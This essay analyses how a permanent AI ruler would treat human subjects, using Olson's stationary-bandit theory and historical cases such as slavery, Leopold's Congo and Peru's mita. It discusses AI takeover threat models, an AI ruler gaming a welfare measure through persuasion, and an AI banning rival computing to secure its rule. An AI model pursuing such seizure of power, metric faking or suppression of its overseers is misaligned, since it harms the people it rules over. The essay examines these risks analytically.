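People can invent even under coercion. Stalin's government held engineers in special prison design offices, where Andrei Tupolev and his colleagues designed a successful bomber. They had better food than prisoners in ordinary labour camps and some hope of release. This was enough to get the work done, but far less than a free engineer of Tupolev's ability could have demanded.

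The reply therefore shows that a ruler would probably have to leave some people more than subsistence, but not that it would have to do so for most people, whose work is easier to measure. The reply matters only as long as the ruler cannot get equally good ideas from machines.

### What a rancher wants from cattle

So far, a subject's welfare has meant the income she keeps, but two people with the same income can lead very different lives. A ruler that wants output may not care how much its subjects keep or how well they live. Mökander and Schroeder noted that a system trained by reinforcement learning places no value on anything outside its goal unless its designers add explicit constraints.

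Olson's rancher is a good test of how far an owner's interest extends, because farmers have an obvious financial interest in their animals. In *Animal Welfare, Economics and Policy* (2004), the agricultural economist John McInerney drew a curve of an animal's welfare against its productivity. At first, the two rise together. Animals that are fed, sheltered and treated for disease live better than they would in the wild, and they also grow faster and produce more milk.

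Beyond a certain point, productivity keeps rising but welfare falls, because the farmer gets more from each animal or building by crowding the animals together, breeding them for rapid growth or pushing their bodies closer to their limits. Eventually, the animals reach a biological limit and productivity collapses too. The pursuit of profit gives the farmer a good reason to stop before that collapse, but not at the earlier point where the animals are best off.

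Meat chickens show how far apart the two points can be. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), by Toby Knowles and colleagues, examined 51,000 birds in Britain and found that more than a quarter walked poorly at about 40 days old. It linked the problem mainly to rapid growth. The farmers were raising birds to reach a saleable weight quickly, which a bird can do without walking well.

The owner may even accept lower output from each animal. Suppose that four hens in a cage lay 280 eggs each a year, and that feeding a hen costs as much as 100 eggs. After feed, the cage earns the farmer the value of 720 eggs. If adding a fifth hen crowds the cage so much that each lays only 250, the cage earns 750. Every hen is worse off, but the farmer gains because cages are expensive compared with hens. An AI ruler short of land or energy could make the same calculation about housing people.

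Under an AI ruler, people would probably gain from the early part of McInerney's curve. Vaccines, clean water and safe streets would make people happier and more productive, so a ruler with an encompassing interest would have a reason to provide them. After that, the ruler might get more output from people through longer hours, constant supervision or drugs that kept them awake.

### Whether an owner's interest protects the enslaved

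Thompson expects a patient AI system to look after people it enslaved, and to avoid torturing them if torture reduced their output. Its self-interest would then provide "a shield against gratuitous cruelty".

The history of slavery in the United States gives the claim some support. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that owners ran plantations as businesses and fed adult workers well enough to keep them productive. Many historians disputed their figures and picture of plantation life. But the enslaved population grew after 1808 without large imports of people, which would have been unlikely if owners had routinely starved or killed their workers.

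Much of the cruelty, however, helped owners get more work done. From a record kept by Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana planter, Fogel and Engerman calculated an average of 0.7 whippings per worker per year. In *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975), the historian Herbert Gutman replied that the same record showed a whipping every four or five days, which was often enough to keep everyone on the plantation afraid. An owner who wanted only cotton could have had good reason to use a whip, and Thompson's shield does not cover pain that raises output.

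People's choices after emancipation show how far output had diverged from welfare under slavery. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977) that freed people in the cotton South worked 28 to 37 percent fewer hours per person than they had under slavery. Mothers spent less time in the fields, children started work later and many adults worked shorter days. Output per person fell, so a ruler that judged its success by output would have counted the change as a failure, even though people who could at last choose their own hours evidently preferred the free time.

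The treatment of children is harder to reconcile with Thompson's claim. Richard Steckel found in *A Peculiar Population* (1986) that enslaved American children were among the shortest ever measured, although they caught up considerably as they grew older. He attributed this largely to poor nutrition and noted that their diet seems to have improved when they started working. A patient owner should have fed children well because they would work for decades. Perhaps neglect was profitable because children could recover much of the lost growth later, or perhaps owners misjudged their own interests.

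An owner's patience does not protect people who are cheap to replace, either. Suppose an owner can work someone at a bearable pace for 20 years and get 10 a year, or work him to death in 7 years and get 25 a year. If nobody could replace the worker, the gentler pace would yield more in total, 200 rather than 175. But if a replacement costs 50, the owner averages 7.5 a year at the gentler pace and about 17.9 at the deadly one, after paying for replacements, so even a perfectly patient owner could choose to work people to death. The gentler pace earns more only if a replacement costs more than about 162.

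On most Caribbean sugar islands, more enslaved people died than were born, and for a long time planters bought replacements from Africa. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, replacements became harder to get, and many planters in its colonies began to offer mothers rewards and lighter work. Their interest in keeping people alive rose with the cost of replacing them. An AI ruler's interest would likewise depend on the cost of raising another person or building a machine to do the same work.

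People who are too old or too ill to work have even less protection. A ruler that cared only about output might feed them if younger people worked harder because they expected to be fed in old age too. If feeding them made no difference to anyone's work, the ruler would save money by letting them starve.

Some harms don't reduce what the owner gets. Slave traders sold husbands away from wives and children away from parents when the price was high enough, and the buyers still got the work they had paid for. If people produced as much after losing their families, their privacy or any say in their own lives, an owner that wanted only their output would have no reason to spare them these losses.

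## How the answer depends on what the ruler values

Olson's bandit values his subjects only for the revenue they bring him. An AI ruler might instead want one particular material, or obedience, or a high score on some index of human welfare. Even if it were as patient as the bandit and as good at collecting taxes, it could treat people much better or much worse than he would.

### Money, or a single material

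In 2007 the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, who then wrote as Mencius Moldbug, invented a ruler called Fnargl to argue that an autocrat whom nobody can threaten will govern well. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), the lesson of the parable is that a selfish monarch who was secure enough would keep a small part of the taxes for himself and otherwise do all he could to make the country rich and peaceful.

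Yarvin changed the story in a sequel, *The Fnargland Grand Challenge* (2007). A sailor lands on a new, empty island, 300 miles on each side, and finds a magic ring. Nobody can hurt the wearer, who can kill anyone on the island by snapping his fingers. The sailor forms a company that owns both the ring and the island, and sets out to make it as valuable as possible. Yarvin asks his readers how the sailor should attract settlers, keep them and tax them.

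The sailor's future subjects can stay at home, so he has a reason to rule pleasantly that a permanent AI ruler might lack. Yarvin also acknowledges that the company might make more money by admitting only a few very rich people. A ruler that took over a populated country could copy that policy only by getting rid of everyone else.

McGuire and Olson's model also doesn't support the idea that a secure ruler would keep only a small share, because he would still set the tax rate that maximizes his revenue.

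A ruler of one country that wanted only zinc would have the same interest in the whole economy as one that wanted money, since it could tax everyone, sell the country's cloth and wheat abroad and buy zinc with the proceeds. A ruler of the whole world would not, because it has no foreign market. It would get more zinc only if people mined more, made the miners' tools or grew their food, so it would gain if musicians became miners.

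King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State in a similar spirit. Alexander recounts that Leopold first wanted ivory, which earned less than he had hoped, then turned to rubber when world demand soared. The colony's government forced people to collect rubber and beat, mutilated or killed many who missed their quotas. Alexander puts the deaths at two to fifteen million. He considers the colony a close match for Yarvin's ideal state because one man with overwhelming force ran it like a company.

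Olson's theory can partly explain Leopold's conduct. He had reason to extract rubber quickly, because new plantations in Asia were going to lower the price of wild rubber. But a permanent AI ruler that wanted one material could have a similar reason to hurry if it expected to find a substitute.

Alexander's first objection to Yarvin was that real monarchs are never secure. Only about thirty of eighty-four Roman emperors died of even remotely natural causes. That objection wouldn't apply to a permanent AI ruler, but his other objection, that a monarch may want things besides money, still would. In 1987 the dictator of Burma cancelled banknotes so that he could issue new ones in multiples of nine, a number he liked, and many people lost their life savings.

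Yarvin relied on more than the ruler's self-interest. In *Moldbug Sold Out* (2025), Alexander describes the safeguards in Yarvin's early writing, which include a board of directors who can dismiss the ruler and disable the weapons of anyone who fights for him. The directors represent shareholders, so they would remove a ruler whose cruelty or whims made the country less valuable, and this keeps the ruler pursuing money. Nobody could enforce this on a permanent AI ruler, so it would keep maximizing revenue only if it wanted to.

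### Power, or a doctrine

The economist Ronald Wintrobe distinguished two kinds of dictator in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990). A *tinpot* wants to live well and seeks only as much power as he needs to stay in office, while a *totalitarian* wants power over people for its own sake. Both rely on a mixture of repression and loyalty. If the economy improves and people become more loyal, the tinpot can save money by repressing them less, whereas the totalitarian uses their loyalty to control them more tightly.

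Security would affect these two kinds of ruler differently. Yarvin blamed the terror of the twentieth-century dictatorships on their leaders' fear of being overthrown. A truly secure government, he wrote, "cares what its subjects do, not what they think". That is plausible for a tinpot. If nobody could remove him, he would need repression only to collect his taxes. A perfectly secure totalitarian would still want to control people, and would have fewer reasons to hold back.

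A ruler that wanted power over other countries would need output to pay for its weapons, so Olson's account of how it would tax would still apply. But its own subjects' prosperity can reduce its power over them. People with savings can turn down a job, leave a city or refuse an order, so a ruler that wanted obedience might prefer them poor even if this cost it some revenue.

A ruler devoted to a doctrine would accept such losses too, as Stalin and Mao did when they forced farmers into collectives. Suppose that a weekly day of prayer would cost the ruler 2 in lost taxes and its subjects 5 in lost income. Olson's autocrat would reject the idea because of the lost taxes. A ruler that valued the prayers at 3 would impose them without considering its subjects' loss. A ruler that depends on taxes loses revenue by imposing such a doctrine, but this protects people only from doctrines that the ruler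 values less than the lost revenue.

### Giving subjects some weight

A ruler might also care a little about its subjects. Azfar and McGuire point out that every realistic government behaves partly like a selfish autocracy and partly like a consensus, and that their model can treat it as a weighted mixture of the two. In McGuire and Olson's work, the weights depend on how much of the country's income the rulers earn, but a ruler's values can produce the same mixture.

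Suppose the ruler values each unit of income that its subjects keep at w units of its own. If w is 1/4, four dollars in their pockets are worth as much to it as one dollar in its treasury. It then chooses the tax rate and the amount of public goods to maximize

TY − G + w(1 − T)Y

The first two terms are the autocrat's surplus. The third is the subjects' income after tax, multiplied by the weight. The terms in Y combine into SY − G, where

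S = T + w(1 − T)

This is the formula for a ruling majority's share of extra income, with w in the place of F, the fraction of market income that the majority earns. The ruler follows the reciprocal rule as before, and stops spending on public goods where Y_G = 1/S. It stops raising the tax where

(1 − w)Y + S·Y_T = 0

When w is zero, both conditions are the same as the selfish autocrat's.

In the invented economy, where Y = 20·√G·(1 − T), the ruler's best tax rate is (1 − 2w)/(2 − 2w) for any weight w up to 1/3. The figures below only illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate how any real ruler would behave.

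| Weight on what subjects keep | Tax rate | Public goods | Output | Ruler's surplus | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/4 | 60% | 4 | 16 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 6.25 | 25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 1/10 | 44.4% | 7.7 | 30.9 | 6.0 | 17.1 |
| 1/4 | 33.3% | 11.1 | 44.4 | 3.7 | 29.6 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 14.1 | 56.25 | 0 | 42.2 |

A ruler with a weight of 1/3 behaves like a super-encompassing majority and takes no surplus. But it would still take a dollar from its subjects whenever this cost them less than three dollars.

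A little concern for its subjects makes such a large difference because the selfish ruler has already raised the tax to the point where the last increase earns it almost nothing. If it cuts the rate from 50 to 49 percent and leaves public goods unchanged, it loses 0.005 in revenue and its subjects gain 0.505, about a hundred times as much. Any ruler with a weight above about 1/100 would make that cut. Each further cut loses the ruler more revenue and helps its subjects by a smaller multiple of that loss. At 33 percent, the multiple is about four, so a ruler with a weight of 1/4 stops there.

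The same arithmetic makes slight ill will dangerous. The first row of the table describes a ruler that dislikes its subjects' prosperity, perhaps because it wants them to depend on it. With a weight of −1/4, it gives up only 0.65 of its surplus but cuts what its subjects keep by almost half.

Care and interest can also make up for each other. In the invented economy, a ruling group with no earnings would have to give a weight of 1/3 to what everyone else kept in order to govern as a consensus would. A group that earned one-fifth of all income would need a weight of only 1/6. Interest has the advantage that outsiders can often check it, for example by finding out whether a ruler's businesses pay the tax that everyone else pays. It is much harder for them to find out how much an AI system cares about them.

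A ruler with other income could do more for people than a consensus government. Suppose it earns money from machines that its subjects do not tax or own, and gives its subjects a weight of 1/2. It then charges them no tax and pays for 25 units of public goods itself. Output rises to 100, and its subjects keep all of it. This is the best case for rule by a wealthy AI system. It depends on how much the system cares about its subjects, because other income alone does not lead a ruler to lower taxes.

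### Where modest care fails

With a weight below 1, the ruler gives up a dollar only when its subjects gain more than a dollar as a result. High taxes that discourage work create many opportunities for such trades in the invented economy, even for a ruler that cares only modestly about its subjects, but better methods of extraction remove them.

In the simpler economy without public goods, where output is 100·(1 − t)^e, a weight of 1/4 raises what people keep from 25 to 44.4 if the elasticity e is 1, but only from 7.2 to 9.8 if e is 0.1. The ruler stops taxing for its own benefit when its weight reaches 1/(1 + e), which is 1/2 in the first case and about 0.91 in the second.

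If the ruler can demand a fixed sum from each person, even a weight of 0.91 is not enough to restrain it. The woman who can produce 100 a year and needs 5 works just as hard whatever sum the ruler demands, so each dollar it leaves her costs it a dollar. A ruler with any weight below 1 therefore still demands 95, leaving her only the 5 she needs.

To spare people who produce little, a ruler also has to care about them much more. The person in the earlier example was a burden to a selfish ruler because it could collect only 3 from them, while their land and energy were worth 4 in another use. If the ruler values each unit the person consumes at w times a unit of its own, and the person needs 2 to live, it will spare them when 3 + 2w is at least 4, which means w must be at least 1/2. If machines improve until the person produces nothing, the ruler must supply the 2 itself and still give up the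 4. It will then spare them only if 2w is at least 6, so it must value a unit in that person's hands at least three times as much as a unit in its own.

At that point the ruler's interest no longer gives it any reason for restraint, so restraint depends entirely on its values, and not all values would be enough. Caring about people's earnings gives the ruler no reason to look after them once they earn nothing. But if it cares whether they live, it may feed them regardless of how much they produce.

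Some people hope to live on their investments when machines do the work. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect property rights to last in such a world, particularly on the scale of galaxies. He argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will end up controlling all of it. Under a permanent AI ruler, people's savings would be safe only if the ruler valued respect for property or for the people who owned it.

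The formula also leaves out everything about a person's life except income. Yarvin ran into this problem when he considered what a profit-seeking king would do with subjects who cost more than they produced. One of his answers, Alexander reports, was the "Virtual Option". The state would feed and house such people for life and give them a rich virtual world, but severely restrict their freedom and perhaps seal them in pods.

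Alexander did not find the pods so bad, but he thought most people would fight a civil war rather than enter them. He also doubted that they would save money. Keeping someone in prison costs about $50,000 a year, so the state might do better to give people $40,000 each to live in a pleasant community in the country. That objection holds only while pods are expensive, and their price could fall. A ruler that cared about comfort and dignity but not freedom would choose whichever option was cheaper.

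The formula also treats income the same no matter who receives it. If a policy costs one family everything it has and makes another richer by slightly more, the ruler counts it as an improvement.

A ruler that wants a high score on some measure of welfare poses a different problem. Suppose it aims to raise people's reported satisfaction with life and has 10 units to spend. Each unit spent on clinics raises both real and reported satisfaction by 1. Each unit spent on persuading people to give happier answers raises reported satisfaction by 2 but leaves real satisfaction unchanged, so the ruler spends all 10 on persuasion.

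Giving welfare more weight makes this worse, because the ruler then moves money from its own projects into more persuasion. People would be better off with a measure that is harder to fake than to improve. Child deaths might be one, since a ruler that had to count every child would find it hard to lower the figure without saving lives. But a permanent ruler would have a long time to look for easier ways to fake it, and its subjects could not change the measure when they noticed the faking.

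Even a ruler that sincerely wanted people to flourish could be wrong about what that required. Elected governments are often wrong too, but voters who dislike the result can replace them. A ruler that nobody could remove would correct its mistakes only if it noticed them and cared that its subjects disagreed.

### Whether a slightly caring AI would spare people

Very weak care for people might still be enough if sparing them took almost none of the ruler's resources. A common reply to fears about AI systems far more capable than people is that such systems could draw on the resources of the whole solar system, and so might leave the Earth alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) considers an AI system that surrounds the Sun with a shell of machines to collect its light. He calculates that leaving a gap for the Earth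 would lose the system about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light.

Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it but would say no, because being able to afford something is not a reason to pay for it. Offering him a biscuit in return would not help much, because although he might want the biscuit, he would not pay $77 for it.

The comparison holds for a ruler that gives people no weight, and for some rulers that give them a little. Suppose the system values a unit of energy left to people a thousandth as much as a unit spent on paperclips, and values each additional paperclip as much as the last. However wealthy it becomes, it will spend the next unit on paperclips, because it always values that use more.

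The result is very different if the system has several aims and cares less about advancing each one further as it achieves more of it. In one standard model of such preferences, the system divides its resources among its aims in proportion to their weights. If a billionth of its concern were for people, it would spend a billionth of its income on them, about twice what the sunlight costs. Some billionaires behave like this. Alexander pointed out to Yarvin that Bill Gates was working on curing malaria and Warren Buffett was trying to give his money away, and that people that rich often find other things more interesting than getting richer.

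The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that AI systems might well care about people at least this much, and that it therefore mattered that sparing us would take few of their resources. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rejected the idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect training to give AI systems strange preferences that something other than present-day humans would satisfy better. Even a system that liked keeping something like humans around might prefer to replace them with something it liked more. For example, people have been fond of dogs for thousands of years, but have bred some that can barely breathe.

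This is a stronger argument than the one about Arnault, because it allows that the system cares. How much weight the system gives matters less if it gives it to the wrong thing. But the argument needs a further step to conclude that everyone dies. Human children also acquire odd preferences from a messy process, and many still grow up to care about particular people and not just about whatever would please them most. Nobody yet knows how often training produces this kind of care, or whether it would survive as a system gained power.

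*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, distinguishes three ways people might die. Some might die in the struggle for power, some because the winning AI's industry took over the land or overheated the planet, and some because the AI actively wanted them dead. A small amount of care for people would help most against the damage from industry, where sparing them might mean only a short delay or a slightly more expensive site. It would help less during the struggle, when killing people might be the quickest way to win and the risk of losing could easily outweigh a weak preference for sparing them.

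A system willing to give up a billionth of its income to spare people would not necessarily govern them well. It would leave them enough sunlight to live, and the same slight concern for them might lead it to provide food and medicine too. But if it also had a slight preference for quiet, order or obedience, it could satisfy that preference with just as little of its income.

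## What secure human rulers have done

Economists have tested several of Olson's predictions about human rulers. The most direct evidence comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where stationary bandits have appeared within living memory.

### Stationary bandits in eastern Congo

The Congolese government lost control of much of the east in the 1990s, and armed groups began to tax and govern villages there. One of them, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages in 2017. It punished theft, had its own anthem, and took a census so that it could collect a monthly poll tax.

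*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) reconstructs what such groups did each year from 1995 to 2013 in 239 villages and at the 411 mines attached to them. Official records were little help, so surveyors spent a week in each village, trained residents who knew its history, and checked their accounts against private interviews with six to eight households. The data depend on memories up to twenty years old, although people probably remember who ruled them.

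Two price rises changed what the groups could gain. In 2000, a rush for coltan, an ore used in electronics, pushed its price from $90 to $590 a kilogram, but the price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. A coltan miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, which porters carry out in sacks, while a gold miner finds ten grams at most and can swallow it.

When the coltan price rose, armed groups settled at the mines, taxed sacks of ore on the road out and guarded the miners. They did this mainly near airstrips, where traders could fly the ore out. When the gold price rose, they settled instead in the villages where miners' families spent the money, and sold permits to work. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of taxation and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33.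 (A standard deviation measures how widely the places in the sample typically differ.) The groups settled where they could collect taxes, as Olson would expect. Early states seem to have done the same where harvests were visible.

The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 in gold areas, which suggests groups fought over the mines they wanted to tax. Higher coltan prices also led bandits to dismantle the tax offices and courts they ran in nearby villages. They had apparently maintained the courts for revenue and neglected them once the mines paid better.

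Sánchez de la Sierra measured villagers' welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings (a costly investment there) and migration into the village. Rule by a local or regional militia raised the index by 0.24 standard deviations compared with having no stationary bandit, and rule by army units running illegal protection rackets raised it by 0.32. Rule by outside groups, many of them tied to foreign ethnic interests, brought no measurable gain.

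Bandits may have chosen villages that were already getting richer, so Sánchez de la Sierra also used a 2003 peace agreement, after which several groups withdrew from most of the places they held. With this method, the estimated benefit of militia rule was larger, at 0.71 standard deviations, and there was again no reliable benefit from rule by the main outside group.

The outside groups show that a ruler can provide public goods without making people better off. They guarded mines in 62 percent of the years they held power and ran tax administrations in the villages, both as often as the regional militias did. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference in outcomes to how much the rulers cared about the population's welfare as well as their own revenue.

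That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The benefits of militia rule came from regional militias, yet households regarded them as legitimate in only 20 percent of cases, hardly more than the 17 percent for outside groups. Violence may explain part of the difference between the two, because outside groups carried out 60 percent of the 931 recorded attacks on villages.

*On the Ends of the State*, a related study by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, gives Olson his strongest support. It examines an international military operation that permanently stopped bandits from taxing certain Congolese villages. The same bandits then plundered those villages violently. Their character is unlikely to have changed so suddenly, but they no longer had any future taxes to lose. The result also suggests that people could make an AI ruler more dangerous if they threatened its future income but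 could not disarm it.

### Time in power and property rights

Olson and three colleagues looked for the same effect among heads of government in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996). They predicted that autocrats who expected to last would protect property better. They could not observe these expectations, so they used the time an autocrat had already ruled as a substitute. This is reasonable because autocrats faced a 32 percent chance of a coup attempt in their first year and less than 10 percent in most years after their sixth.

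Clague and colleagues used six measures of how safe property and contracts were between 1969 and 1990:

- the share of money that people kept in banks rather than in cash
- two ratings of risk for foreign investors
- the government's credit rating
- inflation
- the extra price of foreign currency on the black market

They compared between 53 and 174 autocrats, depending on the measure. Longer rule was associated with safer property on all six measures, and the relationship was statistically significant for three. In a country with an income of $2,500 per person, one investor rating rose from 16.7 out of 50 after two years of an autocrat's rule to 20.1 after 25 years. When they followed each country over time, five of the six measures improved significantly as an autocrat stayed in power. The improvement was clearest under autocrats without even a partly effective legislature to restrain them,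 as the theory predicts.

It is less certain that long rule caused the improvement, since good policies might also keep a ruler in power. Clague and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by using the autocrat's age on taking office and his predecessor's time in power as substitutes for the length of his rule. Only two of the results were statistically significant, and one of those, for money kept in banks, went against the theory. Both substitutes were poor predictors of how long an autocrat would last, so the test is weak evidence either way.

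The study also tests only part of Olson's argument. An autocrat who taxed at the revenue-maximizing rate but never confiscated anything could score well on all six measures. Longer rule also brought diminishing gains. In these estimates, each doubling of an autocrat's time in power added about 0.9 points to that rating. Even if the pattern held for a thousand years, the rating would reach only about 25 out of 50. On four of the six measures, democracies that had lasted 25 years did better than autocrats who had ruled for as long.

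A permanent post does not always give a ruler a lasting stake. Goldberg, in *Bankers, Bandits, and a Folk Theorem*, compared two men whom the English king appointed to rule New England with almost identical absolute powers. Joseph Dudley, a local man, took office in 1686 as temporary president. He and his associates promoted and directed a bank that would lend against land. Edmund Andros, the permanent governor, arrived from outside later that year. He declared the colony's land titles invalid and made owners petition him to confirm them, and the bank's backers abandoned the project in 1688. Goldberg argues that Dudley behaved like a stationary bandit because his future lay in the colony, while Andros, whose future lay elsewhere, behaved like a roving one. Two men are a very small sample.

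### Landowners and conscripts in Peru

From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the *mita*, Spain required more than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their men at a time to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts on either side of the mita's boundary. On the stretch Dell studied, the two sides had similar terrain, populations and taxes before the mita began, so the mita probably caused the later differences between them.

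Those differences lasted almost two centuries after the mita ended. In 2001, households in former mita districts consumed about 25 percent less than those across the boundary. Stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among schoolchildren aged six to nine in the former mita districts.

Dell's explanation begins with land ownership. Large estates developed mostly outside the mita districts, because Spain did not want landowners competing for the conscripts inside them. The landowners had secure property from the seventeenth century and used their political connections to get roads built. Small farmers still use those roads, although the estates were gone by the end of the 1970s. In the mita districts, the Peruvian government later abolished communal landholding without giving peasants enforceable titles, and confiscation, revolts and banditry followed.

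This supports Olson's claim that people with a lasting stake in a place may improve it for their own benefit, although Dell presents her explanation as a hypothesis. The landowners did not set out to enrich the people who worked for them. They compare well with a state that sent men to the mines, but independent farmers with secure land might have done better.

The Spanish Crown is a harder case for Olson, because it ran the mita for nearly 240 years. It showed some restraint by limiting the draft to a seventh of the men, and its officials had reason to fear destroying the population, as earlier Spanish mining had done in the Caribbean. But this restraint protected the supply of miners and did little to make the districts prosperous. By 1689, the ratio of men to women was 22 percent lower in mita districts than outside them. Even a patient ruler, if it mainly wanted silver, had much less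 reason to build roads for its miners than to keep them alive.

### The king who owned a country

Leopold II held the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908, so he came unusually close to the Italian villager's idea of a king who owns his country. Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920.

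Leopold handed much of the rubber trade to private companies. Abir, one of the two largest, had a 30-year contract, which should have given it some reason to preserve what it exploited. But its European agents earned more when they collected more rubber, and they had armed men to enforce their demands. The companies killed chiefs who refused to cooperate and installed outsiders who would enforce the quotas. They had little reason to build anything, because collecting wild rubber took no training and they could ship it out by river. *Blood Rubber* (2016), an earlier draft by Lowes and Montero, describes how people struggled to meet their quotas as the rubber ran out.

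Lowes and Montero compared people on either side of the old company boundaries, which officials had drawn along river basins when Europeans knew little about the interior. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people inside the boundaries had less education, less wealth and worse health. A separate survey of 520 people in a town on one boundary asked about their ancestral villages. Chiefs in villages inside the boundary were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and did less to maintain roads and schools. People from those villages were more trusting and more willing to share, perhaps because they had learned to rely on one another.

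Leopold's rule of the Congo is evidence that ownership is not enough to restrain a ruler. Olson's theory can explain why Leopold built so little for a population from which he wanted only rubber. The deaths are harder to explain, since they left fewer people to collect rubber, but his agents bore little of that long-term loss. An AI ruler might avoid this problem by governing directly, but would face it again if it rewarded subordinate systems for what they extracted each month.

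### Stalin, Mao and other dictators

Writing on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen questioned Olson's theory on the grounds that settled rulers such as Stalin and Mao may have wanted power more than revenue. Both ruled for decades, and both pursued farm policies that led to famines that killed millions. Olson's theory predicts that a ruler who expects to stay in power will avoid such policies, because they reduce the revenue he can collect later.

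Even a ruler who mainly wants power needs revenue to pay for it. Olson argued in *Power and Prosperity* that Stalin was an exceptionally effective tax collector. His state took the income from land and factories, kept ordinary wages low and paid bonuses for extra output. Workers gave up most of what they produced but still had a reason to produce more. Stalin spent the proceeds on heavy industry and weapons, so his desire for power gave him a strong interest in output.

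This explains Stalin's wage policy much better than it explains the famines. Clague and colleagues allowed for such exceptions. They noted that a leader's charisma may rest on an ideology hostile to markets, and that property rights would then deteriorate as he stayed in power. Their data cannot show how common this is, because they begin after Stalin's death and leave out most communist countries. Long-ruling autocrats may protect property better on average, but people under a single permanent ruler would have to live with that ruler even if it were one of the exceptions.

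Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2003) found no systematic difference between democracies and other noncommunist governments in economic or social policy, including taxation, education and social spending. Their paper, *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, compared 142 countries using averages for 1960 to 1990. They allowed for differences in income, population, age and legal tradition, and treated communist countries separately.

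Mulligan and colleagues did find differences in policies that help a ruler stay in office. Undemocratic governments were more likely to use torture, execution and censorship, and spent about 3 percentage points more of national income on their armed forces. The researchers suggest that interest groups can influence economic policy under any government, and that dictators mainly stop these groups from choosing who governs.

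The finding counts against McGuire and Olson's prediction that autocrats tax more heavily, though official figures may miss some of what autocrats take. It is only limited reassurance about a permanent AI ruler, because interest groups may have influenced human dictators who needed the groups' money, work or support, and an AI ruler might need none of these.

### Why rulers block growth

Rulers can also protect their position by holding back the economy, as Cowen suspected. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed a similar idea, the *political replacement effect*, in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). They argued that rulers may block new technology or better institutions that would strengthen the people who could replace them.

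According to Acemoglu and Robinson, rulers are most likely to block economic development when they are neither fully secure nor exposed to strong competition. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a railway would raise a ruler's income from 100 to 120, but he gets nothing if he loses power. He gains from the railway only if it reduces his chance of keeping power by less than a sixth.

| Ruler's position | Risk of losing power without the railway | Risk with the railway | Expected income without it | Expected income with it | Choice |
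|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully secure | 0% | 0% | 100 | 120 | Builds |
| Partly secure | 5% | 30% | 95 | 84 | Blocks |
| Strong competition | 60% | 50% | 40 | 60 | Builds |

A partly secure ruler is the most likely to block a railway, because he could survive without it and has the most to fear from the change it would bring. A secure ruler builds it because nobody can use it against him, and a ruler with strong competitors builds it because his subjects might otherwise support a rival who would. Acemoglu and Robinson argued that this helps explain why the landed elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary blocked industrial development in the nineteenth century while Britain and Germany industrialized. They added that a foreign threat can make rulers less likely to block growth, since a backward country may lose a war.

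A ruler may even give up revenue to keep possible rivals poor. *Economic Policy under Nondemocratic Institutions* (Acemoglu 2026) models an elite that taxes the middle class above the revenue-maximizing rate if wealth would help the middle class gain power. The tax is higher when the elite receives income from natural resources, because it then has more to gain from staying in power.

The risk of losing power changes the earlier conclusion that outside income does not affect a ruler's choices. Suppose the railway would raise that risk only from 5 to 15 percent. A ruler with no other income builds it, because his expected income is 102 with the railway and 95 without it. If he also receives 200 from oil for as long as he rules, his expected income is 272 with the railway and 285 without it, so he blocks it. An AI ruler with a large income from its own machines would have the same reason to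 sacrifice growth in the human economy for a little more security.

Acemoglu gives another reason for excessive taxes. An elite that runs its own businesses may tax competing employers so that they hire fewer workers and wages fall. In McGuire and Olson's model, by contrast, a ruling group with a large share of market income wants lower taxes. An AI ruler that competed with people for electricity might act like Acemoglu's elite and tax their businesses to make its own electricity cheaper.

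An AI ruler certain of its position would not need to block growth to avoid being replaced. It could let people become rich, educated and well organized, though it might still tax them heavily.

An AI ruler that was unsure of its position might be worse. Its most dangerous rivals would probably be other AI systems, or people who could build them, so it might encourage farming and medicine but ban independent chip factories, data centres and computer science. If those industries would have made people much richer, people could lose a great deal from the ban, while a ruler with its own machines could lose very little.

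A ruler's restraint depends on how secure it believes it is. An AI that no human institution could remove might still overestimate the danger from a rival. It would probably be least certain of its security soon after taking power, which is also when human autocrats face the most coups. Even if it later became more restrained, the damage it had already done might last, as damage did in Peru and the Congo.

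### What human rulers needed

Even the most powerful human rulers depended on other people to carry out their orders. Clague and colleagues point out that an autocrat cannot personally overpower his subjects. He stays in power because each officer expects the other officers to obey him, and he can fall quickly if that expectation changes. The NDC-R needed 2,377 fighters and administrators to tax 38,480 adults, about one for every sixteen. Leopold's companies needed village chiefs to enforce their quotas.

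Human rulers had to feed and often pay their soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse an order, desert or warn their relatives. An AI ruler that used machines for this work would not face these restraints, so its absolute rule may be harsher than absolute rule by humans has been.

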